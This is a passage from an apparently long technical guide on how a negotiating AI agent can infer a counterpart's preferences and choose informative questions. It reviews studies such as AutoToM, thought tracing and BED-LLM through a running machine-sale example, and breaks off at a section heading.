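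The results with one user are more relevant to Asha, because she can't install a module in Ben's agent. In those results, the full method reached 0.46 and the offers-only version 0.45, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 500 runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that one agent reaches more agreements by adding statements to its own module. It also doesn't show whether that agent's principal gets better terms, because Konishi and colleagues measured agreements and not each party's share.

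The squared errors are weak evidence that the module inferred what the parties wanted. The full method's error of 159 means that its estimates were typically off by about 12.6 points, for options worth between 0 and 60. Konishi and colleagues describe their accuracy as high, but this error is only 16% lower than that of a program that ignores the negotiation and answers "10" for every option. Ten is the midpoint of the average issue, which runs from 0 to 20 because each party's best options add up to 100 points over five issues. Such a program would have a squared error of 189 on the published score tables, if every option counts equally, which matches the offers-only module. Direct guessing, with an error of 163, is almost as good as the full method.

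The estimation errors also don't explain how often the parties agreed. When all six parties used direct guesses, they agreed less often than with no module, even though the leading party's guesses were nearly as accurate as the full method's. The offers-only module had the largest error, yet its agreement rate was 0.56. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because its accuracy was more even across the parties, but the offers-only module was the least even, with errors ranging from 112 for one party to 324 for another.

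Squared error may have missed something useful, such as a correct ranking of the issues. Konishi and colleagues did not report top-priority accuracy or τ, so their results don't show whether it did. The module may also have given the agents a steadier basis for their proposals than direct guesses, which could change from round to round. Even without a module, an agent proposed a valid deal at some point in 97% of runs, but the negotiations often ended on a different deal, so finding an acceptable one was not the main difficulty.

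The list of hypotheses can cause errors. For example, the Environmental League cares about only two issues, worth 55 and 45 points. Konishi and colleagues say they used Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. If the weights follow that method's ranking formula, the closest hypothesis gives those issues 33 and 27 points and divides the other 40 among issues the League doesn't care about. This may be why direct guessing did better on the League, with an error of 129 against 201 for the full method. A builder should include hypotheses in which some issues have no weight.

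All of this comes from one scenario and one model, which newer models now outperform. The method also doesn't estimate reservation values, so Asha's agent would need another way to judge when Ben might walk away.

### A direct test of the probabilities

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, measured the inference itself, using 150 conversations about dividing food, water and firewood, like those in *NegotiationToM*. At each of 1,054 turns, every method assigned a probability to each of the six possible orders in which the other person might prioritize the three items.

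Cui and Lin scored the methods with the Brier score. Here, that is the average squared difference between the probability a method gave each of the six rankings and the correct value, which is 1 for the true ranking and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and giving every ranking the same probability scores 0.139. Apart from the keyword rules, the methods in the table used versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

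| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Scoring each ranking against the whole conversation | 0.085 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.139 |
| Asking the model for the probabilities | 0.163 |
| Scoring each new message and multiplying | 0.176 |

Scoring each message and multiplying the results is the textbook form of Bayesian updating, but the ranking it rated most likely was correct only 12.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Its estimates also got worse as the conversation went on. Cui and Lin conclude that the model's scores for single messages aren't reliable as probabilities. Multiplying them therefore compounds the errors. A message can also be hard to interpret alone, since "yes, that works for me" is unclear without the proposal before it.

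A larger model didn't solve the problem. Cui and Lin asked a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about the other person's ranking five times at each turn and used the share of answers for each ranking as its probability. These probabilities scored 0.194, worse than giving every ranking the same probability.

These results show that Bayes' rule can't make up for bad likelihoods. They don't show that the method of Konishi and colleagues fails, because there a parser reads the conversation history and a fixed formula supplies the likelihoods, whereas Cui and Lin took the likelihoods from the model's own scores. Before letting the agent rely on the module, a builder should compute its Brier score on trial negotiations and compare it with the score that equal probabilities would get.

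For the sale, one option is to handle offers with the formula and score the statements together, using the whole conversation each time. The module should then start from equal probabilities at every turn, or it will count early messages more than once. Neither paper tested this combination.

### When there are many issues

The number of hypotheses grows very quickly as issues are added. With *n* issues and *m* possible preference shapes for each, there are *n*! × *m*<sup>*n*</sup> hypotheses. Konishi and colleagues had 120 rankings and 720 combinations of shapes, or 86,400 hypotheses about each party. Ten issues with three shapes each would give more than 200 billion.

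Hindriks and Tykhonov deal with this by learning about each issue separately. The program keeps one set of probabilities for each issue's weight, with possible values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and another for its shape. When it updates one issue, it treats its current estimates for the others as correct. Ten issues with 11 possible weights and three shapes then need only 140 probabilities. However, an early mistake about one issue can distort the estimates for the rest.

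This version was tested on a ten-issue negotiation with about seven million possible deals. The learning agents still stayed fairly close to the efficient deals, but they performed only about as well as the agent that assumed equal priorities. The learning agent without prior knowledge of the domain also made some offers that were worse for both sides than an earlier offer.

Asha's agent doesn't need this shortcut in the sale. It already knows that Ben wants a low price, early delivery and a long warranty, so it only has to estimate his weights. There are 66 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among three issues in steps of 0.1, including Ben's true weights and cases where an issue has no weight. There are 1,001 ways for five issues and 92,378 for ten, which ordinary code can still update after every message.

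## Tracking hypotheses when the issues cannot be listed in advance

A module that estimates weights can only learn about the issues its builder listed. Suppose Ben is buying the machine for a new factory that opens in four weeks. There won't be room for the machine for another three weeks, and it must be running on opening day. Nobody has told Asha's agent about the factory, and its list of issues contains only price, delivery and warranty.

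Ben's agent turns down delivery in six weeks, even with a discount, so the module raises its estimate of how much delivery time matters to him. Asha's agent then offers to ship tomorrow, and Ben's agent asks whether Asha could hold the machine for three weeks and then send someone to install it. A module that assumes earlier is always better can't explain this reply. Hindriks and Tykhonov's program could do a little better, since it also considers preferences that peak at one point. It might learn that Ben wants delivery in three weeks, but not that he would pay for installation, because installation isn't on its list of issues.

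When the issues cannot be listed in advance, an agent can keep several hypotheses about what Ben is trying to achieve. A language model proposes them in ordinary sentences and judges how well each one explains what Ben's agent does.

### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. Planning starts from what someone wants and believes and works out what they should do. Inverse planning starts from what they did and works back to the wants and beliefs behind it:

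1. Propose goals and beliefs that the person might have.
2. For each combination, ask how likely the observed behaviour would be if it were true.
3. Use Bayes' rule to move probability towards the combinations that made the behaviour likely.
4. Drop the hypotheses that have little probability left and propose new ones.

The method has to consider goals and beliefs together, because the same goal leads to different actions under different beliefs. If Ben's agent believes that delivery always takes six weeks, it may never ask for three-week delivery, even if Ben badly needs it.

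In earlier inverse-planning programs, researchers had to write out the possible goals, beliefs and actions for each situation. A language model can propose them from a description of the situation and estimate the likelihoods.

### How AutoToM decides what to model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also automated the choice of which mental states to consider. Their method answers one question about one person at a time:

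1. A language model identifies the person and divides the text into timesteps, one for each thing that person does or says. It records the state of the world at each step.
2. The model proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that could answer the question. These can include the person's goal, belief and observation, meaning what they saw or heard. For nested questions, the belief can cover another person's mind. At first the method uses only the last timestep.
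3. The model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the method discards the implausible ones. For example, it would drop the hypothesis that someone saw into a closed room.
4. The model estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, such as how likely an action is given a certain belief and goal. The method multiplies these and sums over the variables that the question doesn't ask about, which gives a probability for each answer.
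5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the method tries adding other hidden variables and keeps the one that helps most. If none helps enough, it includes the previous timestep and tries again.

To decide whether an answer is certain enough, AutoToM calculates a utility:

Utility = −*H* − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

Here *H* is the entropy of the answer probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The second term penalises complicated models. AutoToM stops when the utility reaches −0.693.

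In one of the test stories, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM first uses only her observation and belief, and gives each answer a probability of 0.50. The utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low. It then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. The utility rises to −0.195, and the method stops.

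AutoToM's threshold for stopping is lenient. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%. An agent about to make an offer it can't withdraw would need a stricter threshold.

Starting from the last timestep is also risky in a negotiation. In another example, a man looking for a salmon takes 23 actions and is about to open the microwave. The last action alone gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is inside, so AutoToM does not use the other 22. The man has no reason to mislead anyone, but Ben's agent might have one. A bluff that pointed clearly to one answer would stop the method from checking earlier messages that contradicted it.

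### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM with GPT-4o on five benchmarks and compared it with GPT-4o alone and with SimToM, the perspective filter.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | With SimToM | With AutoToM | AutoToM's calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 32 |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 77.5% | 86.9% | 14 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 75.5% | 31 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 47.6% | 81.4% | 35 |
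| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 36 |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.4% | 80.9% | 30 |

Most of these questions are about beliefs, but two of the benchmarks include questions about goals, which are closer to what a negotiating agent needs to infer. AutoToM raised accuracy on goals from 32.3% to 62.3% on MMToM-QA and from 57.0% to 77.0% on MuMA-ToM. The 62.3% is only about 12 points better than guessing, since MMToM-QA offers two answers per question. SimToM did worse on goals than GPT-4o alone on both benchmarks (26.3% and 43.5%).

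All five benchmarks also provide the possible answers, so the scores measure how well AutoToM weighs hypotheses when the right one is available, not how often it would generate the right one itself. In the sale, nobody gives Asha's agent a list that includes a factory opening, so the agent would have to generate that possibility itself.

AutoToM used an average of 30 calls to the model and 11,300 tokens per question. An agent that used it to answer one question after each of six messages would make about 180 calls. Reading every timestep on MMToM-QA took 117 calls per question and raised accuracy by only one point. Across all five benchmarks, it lowered average accuracy to 78.0%, perhaps because irrelevant steps were distracting. Using only the last timestep took only 17 calls, but accuracy fell to 68.7%.

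A builder may not need to automate the choice of variables. When Zhang and colleagues specified the variables by hand for each benchmark, average accuracy was 82.7%, slightly higher than with the full method. For a negotiation, the builder can decide to model Ben's goal and his agent's beliefs.

In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models. That comparison dates from 2025, and newer models may gain less from the method. A 2026 follow-up, *MindZero* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, tries to reduce the computation needed through training instead of prompting. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to track several hypotheses quickly enough for real-time assistance.

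### Carrying hypotheses from one message to the next

AutoToM builds a new model for each question. In a negotiation, it would be more natural to keep a set of hypotheses and revise it after each message. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that works this way, called thought tracing. It is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that track something hidden with a set of weighted guesses.

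The language model first infers what the person has perceived, then writes four hypotheses about their thoughts. After each event, it updates the text of every hypothesis. When the person acts or speaks, the model rates how likely that was under each hypothesis, choosing from six phrases that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". This worked better than using the probabilities the model assigns to words. If most of the weight falls on a few hypotheses, the method redraws four from the existing set in proportion to their weights, so strong hypotheses are copied and weak ones disappear. If the four become too similar, the model paraphrases them. It also writes a weighted summary for each step, and the method adds these summaries to the prompt with the original story.

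The gains were mainly on beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy on a reworded version of ToMi rose from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for step-by-step reasoning. Thought tracing by itself made all four models worse on goals. The table shows accuracy on the goal questions in a version of MMToM-QA that replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters.

| Model | Direct question | Thought tracing | Thought tracing, then step-by-step reasoning |
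|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 37.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6% | 21.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7% | 29.6% | 40.8% |

Even the best of these scores is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues read the errors and found a common cause. When someone searching a house kept passing an object without touching it, the models often picked that object as the one the person wanted. But a person who sees an object repeatedly and keeps searching is probably looking for something else. A negotiating agent could make the same mistake about an issue that keeps coming up. If Asha's agent offers a longer warranty three times and Ben's agent never responds to it, that is evidence that Ben doesn't care much about the warranty.

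Much of the benefit on beliefs seems to come from working out what the person had perceived, with less coming from reweighting the hypotheses. When Kim and colleagues weighted all the hypotheses equally, accuracy on the reworded ToMi fell by 1.8 to 4.3 points across three models, compared with 12.8 to 19.5 points when they removed the perception step.

### Inferring a preference from a choice

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tried to infer preferences, so their task is the closest of these to estimating what Ben wants. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about which restaurants a person prefers. At each step, it estimated how likely each possible move was under each hypothesis. The method then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

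In the first experiment, the person can at first see only a Chinese restaurant. They walk past a Mexican restaurant to a room where they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then go back and eat at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The method gave this ranking 48.4% of the probability. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% with a single step-by-step prompt. Spreading the probability evenly over the 20 hypotheses would have given it 5%.

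Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, which have a model reason or reflect repeatedly, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%. Both raised the estimated probability that the person preferred Chinese food, because the person ended up with it. The same error would lead Asha's agent to treat whatever Ben's agent finally accepts as what Ben wanted. If Ben's agent first asks for installation and settles for a discount after Asha refuses, the first request is better evidence of his aim.

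The experiment used only one path through the rooms and ran each method ten times. The right ranking was among the 20 hypotheses. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the method gave the same ranking just 0.3%, so it had accounted for what the person could see and choose.

### Inferring intentions in conversation

People in these stories mostly move around and look for things, whereas a negotiating agent mostly sees messages. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar method in Sotopia, a simulated environment where two agents with private goals hold a conversation. Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o proposes three to five intentions the partner might have. After each of the partner's messages, GPT-4o estimates how likely the message was under each intention and updates the probabilities. A much smaller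 model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes the agent's replies with the intentions and their probabilities in its prompt. When no intention stands out, the prompt encourages it to ask a question.

Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well the conversations went. They did not measure how often this method inferred the right goal.

| Version of the agent | Goal score, all 90 scenarios | Overall score, all 90 scenarios | Goal score, 14 hard scenarios |
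|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| With estimated intentions | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| With the partner's true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |

Using the estimates raised the goal score by about two-thirds as much as knowing the partner's true intention did, but by only an eighth as much on the hard scenarios. Xia and colleagues emphasise that the estimates led to a higher overall score than the true intention did. They report a 9.0% overall gain, although the scores in the table imply about 10%. The overall score averages seven measures, such as relationship and knowledge, so the goal score matters more for a principal who wants a good deal.

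Part of the gain could come from GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o scored 8.19 on goals when it wrote the replies itself, and the experiment did not test having GPT-4o advise the small model without using probabilities. A builder running this comparison should use the same model for inference and replies.

### When the true aim is missing

None of these methods can assign probability to an aim that nobody has proposed. Xia and colleagues describe no step for adding intentions during the conversation. In thought tracing, sampling from the existing hypotheses only copies them, and paraphrasing only rewords them, so a new aim can enter only if the model happens to introduce it while updating a hypothesis.

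Rescaling the probabilities can hide the gap, as it can with fixed weights. Suppose Asha's agent starts with three equally likely hypotheses about Ben: he wants the machine as soon as possible, he is using delivery to get a lower price, or he is worried about breakdowns. The likelihoods below are invented. The last column adds a fourth hypothesis, that he needs the machine running by a fixed date, with a starting probability of 0.1.

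| Hypothesis | Likelihood of refusing six weeks | Likelihood of asking for storage and installation | Probability with three hypotheses | Probability with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Lower price | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fear of breakdowns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Running by a fixed date | 0.9 | 0.9 | None | 0.61 |

After Ben's agent refuses six weeks, "as soon as possible" is the most probable hypothesis, at 0.53. The request for storage and installation is equally unlikely under all three original hypotheses, so their probabilities don't change, and the agent tracking them would keep trying to ship the machine tomorrow. The problem shows up only in the average likelihood before rescaling, which falls from 0.57 for the refusal to 0.10 for the request. When it drops this far, the scaffold should ask the model for new explanations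 in a new prompt that omits the old ones.

The new hypothesis will fit the messages that prompted it, so a good fit to them is weak evidence. Thought tracing has this problem at every step, because the model updates the hypotheses after reading an action, then rates how well they explain that same action. A strict version of sequential Monte Carlo would correct for this, but Kim and colleagues left the correction out because most commercial models don't provide the probabilities it needs. Asha's agent can instead give a new hypothesis a low starting probability and test it on something that hasn't happened yet. For example, it could offer Ben's agent a choice between delivery tomorrow at a discount and delivery in three weeks with installation, at full price. Only the fixed-date hypothesis clearly predicts that Ben's agent will choose the second.

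### Similar hypotheses and repeated evidence

According to Zhang and colleagues, AutoToM's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses resemble each other. Asha's agent might consider whether Ben needs the machine for a factory opening or a trade fair. The messages so far fit both hypotheses equally well, but the language model may still rate one at 0.9 and the other at 0.7, and a few more such updates would turn that arbitrary difference into a strong preference.

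Near-duplicates also distort the starting probabilities. If three of four hypotheses are versions of "Ben is in a hurry", that idea starts with 75% of the probability. The builder can reduce both problems by merging hypotheses that would lead the agent to make the same offer. Asha's agent doesn't need to know whether the deadline is an opening or a fair unless that changes what it should propose.

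Repeating the same evidence inflates confidence here just as it does with fixed weights. If Ben's agent says three times in different words that six weeks is too late, and the scaffold counts each message separately, "as soon as possible" rises from 0.53 to 0.83 in the example with three hypotheses, even though the repetitions add no information about why six weeks is too late. Repetitions are harder to catch in free text than in a list of offers, so the scaffold should compare each message with the preference record and update only when the message adds something new. A builder can test this by adding a paraphrase of an old message to a saved transcript and checking whether the probabilities change.

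### Choosing between hypotheses and weights

A fixed list of weights works better when both sides are negotiating over the same written terms and every offer specifies a value for each one. Code can then update the weights with little compute, and the weights show how much of one issue Ben would give up for another, which a sentence such as "Ben needs the machine by a fixed date" does not.

Written hypotheses are worth the extra calls when the list of issues may be wrong. The main signs of this are that Ben's agent asks about something outside the list, rejects a package that Ben should like according to his estimated weights, or sends messages that fit every hypothesis badly. When any of these happens, the agent modeling Ben should look for the missing aim before it refines any weights.

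In the sale, once the fixed date is the leading explanation and has passed a test, the builder's code can add two issues to the list: whether the machine is running by that date and who installs it. The module can then go back to estimating weights, this time for how much each new issue is worth to Ben, and Asha's agent can offer storage and installation in return for her full price.

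## Asking the other side

After Ben's agent offered full price in return for early delivery and a long warranty, the opponent-modelling module gave price only a 0.02 probability of being Ben's top priority, and delivery and warranty 0.49 each. The offer fits both of the likelier hypotheses equally well, so Asha's agent needs new evidence to break the tie. It can wait for another offer or ask a question.

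People tend to overrate how much they can learn by imagining themselves in someone else's place. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to take another person's perspective before judging things such as whether a person was lying or which activities their spouse would enjoy. This made participants less egocentric but no more accurate overall. In the last experiment, participants became more accurate when they learned the other person's views by talking to them. Perspective filtering has the same limit as imagining, because it removes Asha's point of view without supplying Ben's.

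### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is the amount by which a question should reduce the agent's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, here in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. There are two equivalent ways to calculate the gain:

Expected information gain = uncertainty about Ben now − average uncertainty about Ben after the answer

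Expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the agent already knew Ben's preferences

The second is usually easier because a question has few possible answers. Before rounding, the module's probabilities are 0.024 for price-first and 0.488 for each of the others. Suppose Asha's agent asks whether price matters most to Ben. If the agent knew Ben's preferences and could count on a true answer, it would know the answer in advance, so the second term is 0. The gain is therefore the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with a 2.4% chance of "yes", or 0.16 bits.

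If it instead asks whether delivery matters more than warranty, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. A price-first buyer cares equally about delivery and warranty, so they would answer at random, which adds 0.024 bits to the second term. The gain is 0.98 bits, six times the gain from the price question.

These figures assume that Ben's agent always tells the truth. If its answers were true only 80% of the time, Asha's agent would be unsure of the answer even if it knew Ben's preferences, and the gain from the better question would fall to 0.27 bits.

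| Question | Always true | True 90% of the time | True 80% of the time | True 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does price matter most? | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Does delivery matter more than warranty? | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0 |

If one answer in ten is false, the agent loses almost half of the information. So its estimate of the counterpart's honesty can matter as much as its choice of question.

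### When the answer is worth having

A question is useless if Asha's agent would make the same offer whatever the answer, even if the answer is very informative. To decide whether to ask, the agent has to compare the deals it could reach with and without the answer.

Suppose Asha's agent believes Ben will accept any package worth at least 0.6 to him. It could accept the offer from Ben's agent now, or propose one of two packages that are better for Asha.

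| Package | Asha | Ben, if delivery-first | Ben, if warranty-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's offer: full price, early delivery, long warranty | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full price, early delivery, middling warranty | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Full price, middling delivery, long warranty | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If the answer about delivery and warranty is truthful, the agent can propose the package that Ben will accept. Asha then gets 0.75 or 0.65 with about equal probability, an average of 0.70. That is 0.10 more than she gets from Ben's offer, so the question is worth asking unless the delay reduces the deal's value to her by more than about a seventh.

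*When LLM Agents Negotiate* likewise measures how much of the possible surplus agents secure, both before and after subtracting the cost of delay. In its supply-chain setting, theory predicts that rational agents will agree within two rounds whenever both can gain, so spending even one extra round on a question would be a noticeable delay.

In this example, an offer would work even better than a question. Asha's agent could propose early delivery with a middling warranty. If Ben's agent accepts, Asha gets 0.75 without using a round to ask a question, and if it refuses, the warranty probably matters more to Ben. A question is better when there are too many possible packages to try in turn, or when a failed offer would do harm, for example by revealing how much Asha is willing to concede.

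### Choosing questions with BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use expected information gain to choose a language model's questions. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they are likely to reveal. The method needs no training and repeats five steps:

1. The model lists varied hypotheses that fit the answers so far. The method checks each one against every earlier answer and rejects it if the model gives that answer a probability below 0.2. It treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely.
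2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The method uses these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain.
4. It asks the question with the largest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again, keeping the hypotheses that still fit.

Earlier methods often chose the question whose answer was hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues show why this can fail, using the example of a system that is trying to learn which films someone likes. If it asks for their favourite flavour of ice cream, the answer is very uncertain but unrelated to their taste in films. Knowing that taste would leave the answer just as uncertain. The information gain is the difference between these two uncertainties, so it is 0. A question can also fail because its answer is too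 predictable. If Asha's agent asks whether her price is too high, almost any buyer's agent will say yes.

The main test was 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing from yes-or-no answers. Each category had 100 targets, and the model never saw the list. A second copy of the model knew the target and answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target.

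| Category | Model writes its own question | Most uncertain answer | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 88% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 49% | 64% |

Averaged across all models and categories, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of a model writing its own questions. It was still higher when a different model gave the answers, which matters for negotiation because Ben's agent may run on a different model from Asha's.

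Part of the gain comes from checking hypotheses against earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini learned that the target was male, then that he was associated with civil rights, and still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. An agent that only adds answers to its prompt can make a similar mistake about a counterpart, so it needs a separate check.

The method is slower than asking the model for a question directly. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting. Most of the extra time goes into scoring the questions. A simpler variant, which still generates hypotheses and candidate questions but lets the model pick a question without calculating the gain, took 45 minutes. A small set of hypotheses can be enough. In one example, ten hypotheses ranked five candidate questions in the same order as 85 did.

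### Learning what someone likes

The second test is closer to inferring what Ben wants. Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real people and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph about each person's taste. A language model then played each person. The questioner asked five questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After every question, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated them from 1 to 5.

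BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those of every other method, with all the models tested. Choudhury and colleagues call the improvement noticeable and present it only in graphs. The same model that answered the questions also rated how well the recommendations suited the written profile. These ratings don't show how accurately the questioner could identify what the person cared about most, or whether a real person would have been as easy to question.

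For the sale, ordinary code could list the 66 ways to divide Ben's weights in steps of 0.1, work out how a truthful buyer with each set of weights would answer each question, and calculate the gain. The language model would only have to put the chosen question into words. This would avoid relying on the model's own probabilities, which did badly when Cui and Lin used them to infer rankings from conversations.

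### Splitting the possibilities evenly

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version for ambiguous requests. The model writes a set of possible solutions and a few questions, then works out the answer each solution implies to each question. It asks the user the question that divides the solutions most evenly. This maximises the expected information gain if all the solutions are equally likely and the user always answers truthfully.

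In a ten-question version of the animal game, the model listed ten guesses in order and earned 10 points if the correct animal came first, fewer if it came lower, and 0 if it was missing. The table gives the average scores after the last question.

| Model | Model writes one question | Model picks from five | Method picks from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
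| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o-mini got most of the benefit with far fewer calls by writing five questions and picking one itself. The full method needs a call for every pair of solution and question, and makes about 125 calls per turn with 20 solutions and five questions. But letting the model pick lowered Llama's score, so a builder should test this shortcut before relying on it.

The gains were larger on some programming tasks, where code could check exactly what each solution implied. Each question asked the user to confirm or reject a test case. After four questions, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct solutions on APPS was 75.3% with the method and 62.9% without it. On HumanEval, which has easier problems, it was 81.5% with the method and 79.6% without it. Asking what the program should output for a given input raised the APPS share to 87.2%. Open questions like this can reveal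 more because they have more possible answers, but they take a person more effort to answer. In the sale, a truthful answer to "which of the three issues matters most?" would yield 1.14 bits, compared with 0.98 for the question about delivery and warranty.

Both methods treat every remaining hypothesis as equally likely, which would be a mistake in the sale. If Asha's agent gave its three hypotheses equal probabilities, the price question would appear to yield 0.92 bits and the question about delivery and warranty 0.67. The agent would then ask about price, which is the wrong question, because it had ignored the evidence from Ben's offer. A negotiating agent should use the module's probabilities instead.

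Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide when to stop asking questions. In a negotiation, it can stop when no further answer would improve its next offer enough to justify the delay.

### Training a model to ask

Both methods repeat their calculations at every turn. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues instead train the model to ask informative questions directly (*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, workshop paper, July 2026). This changes the model's weights, so it is an alternative to a scaffold.

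Hartmann and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, on 20 Questions by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward combined each question's expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM, with a score that gave five points for identifying the target and took away one for each question that didn't. The score was necessary because a model can earn the information reward without ever guessing correctly. At first the models rarely guessed at all, so the researchers began training with the score alone and added the information reward later.

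The 7B model's success rate more than doubled on categories absent from its training data. The 14B model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran as fast as the untrained models, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long.

Their version of BED-LLM also did worse than the untrained 14B model on animals, whereas Choudhury and colleagues never saw their method lower the success rate. The two groups used different models and different code, so the cause is unclear. The published gains may not carry over to another model.

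The trained skill hardly carried over to another task. In a simulated medical consultation, where the model questioned a patient before choosing an answer, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the 14B model's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The 7B model gave fewer wrong answers when it committed to an answer, but the 14B model gave slightly more. A negotiation differs even more from a guessing game, because the other side may not want to be understood.

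### What changes with a counterpart

In all these tests, the answerer cooperates. The model that answers BED-LLM's questions doesn't remember the earlier ones, so it can't tell what they are leading to. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that people may answer wrongly or say they don't know, but they treat this as random noise and leave it out of the method. Ben's agent, however, remembers the conversation and may gain by misleading Asha's.

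The other agent's false answers will tend to favor its own side. If Asha's agent asks whether price matters most, Ben's agent has a reason to say yes whatever the truth, because this could win Ben a discount. If it would always say yes, Asha's agent learns nothing from the answer, even if Ben's agent is honest about everything else. The builder should use trial negotiations to estimate how often counterparts answer each type of question truthfully.

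A single lie can also make BED-LLM keep rejecting the true hypothesis. Suppose Ben's agent falsely says that warranty matters more than delivery. The method rejects every hypothesis in which delivery matters more, including the true one. If the model proposes the true hypothesis again, the method checks it against the same false answer and rejects it again. An agent facing a counterpart should lower the probability of a hypothesis that conflicts with an answer, but not remove it, so that later offers can raise its probability again.

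Ben's agent may also not know the answer. Its briefing may not cover how Ben would trade delivery against warranty, and a language model may guess instead of saying so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent doesn't know, and that it answers truthfully when it does. The question about delivery and warranty then yields 0.68 bits on average if the agent admits when it doesn't know, but 0.38 bits if it guesses at random, because Asha's agent can't tell the guesses from the real answers. This is a reason to tell Ben's agent that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply and to invite it to check with Ben. But consulting Ben takes time and doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, agents that could consult their users misrepresented flexible preferences as fixed limits more often than those that couldn't.

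Questions give information away too. If Asha's agent asks whether Ben would pay full price for delivery this week, Ben's agent learns that the machine may be ready and that Asha probably cares about price. Ben's agent could then tell the fixed-pie lie and claim that price is Ben's priority too. Asha's agent can estimate this risk before asking by reversing the calculation, listing the weights Ben's agent might attribute to Asha and working out how much the question's wording would change their probabilities. A neutral question about all three issues reveals less than one about the trade she hopes to make.

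Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its expected information gain minus the cost of getting an answer. They kept this cost the same for every question, but a negotiating agent could let it vary with the delay and with what the question reveals to the other side. Information gain is measured in bits and deal value is not, so before subtracting the cost, the agent should convert the information into the improvement it expects in the deal, as in the example where the answer was worth 0.10 to Asha.

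### Questions that are harder to answer falsely

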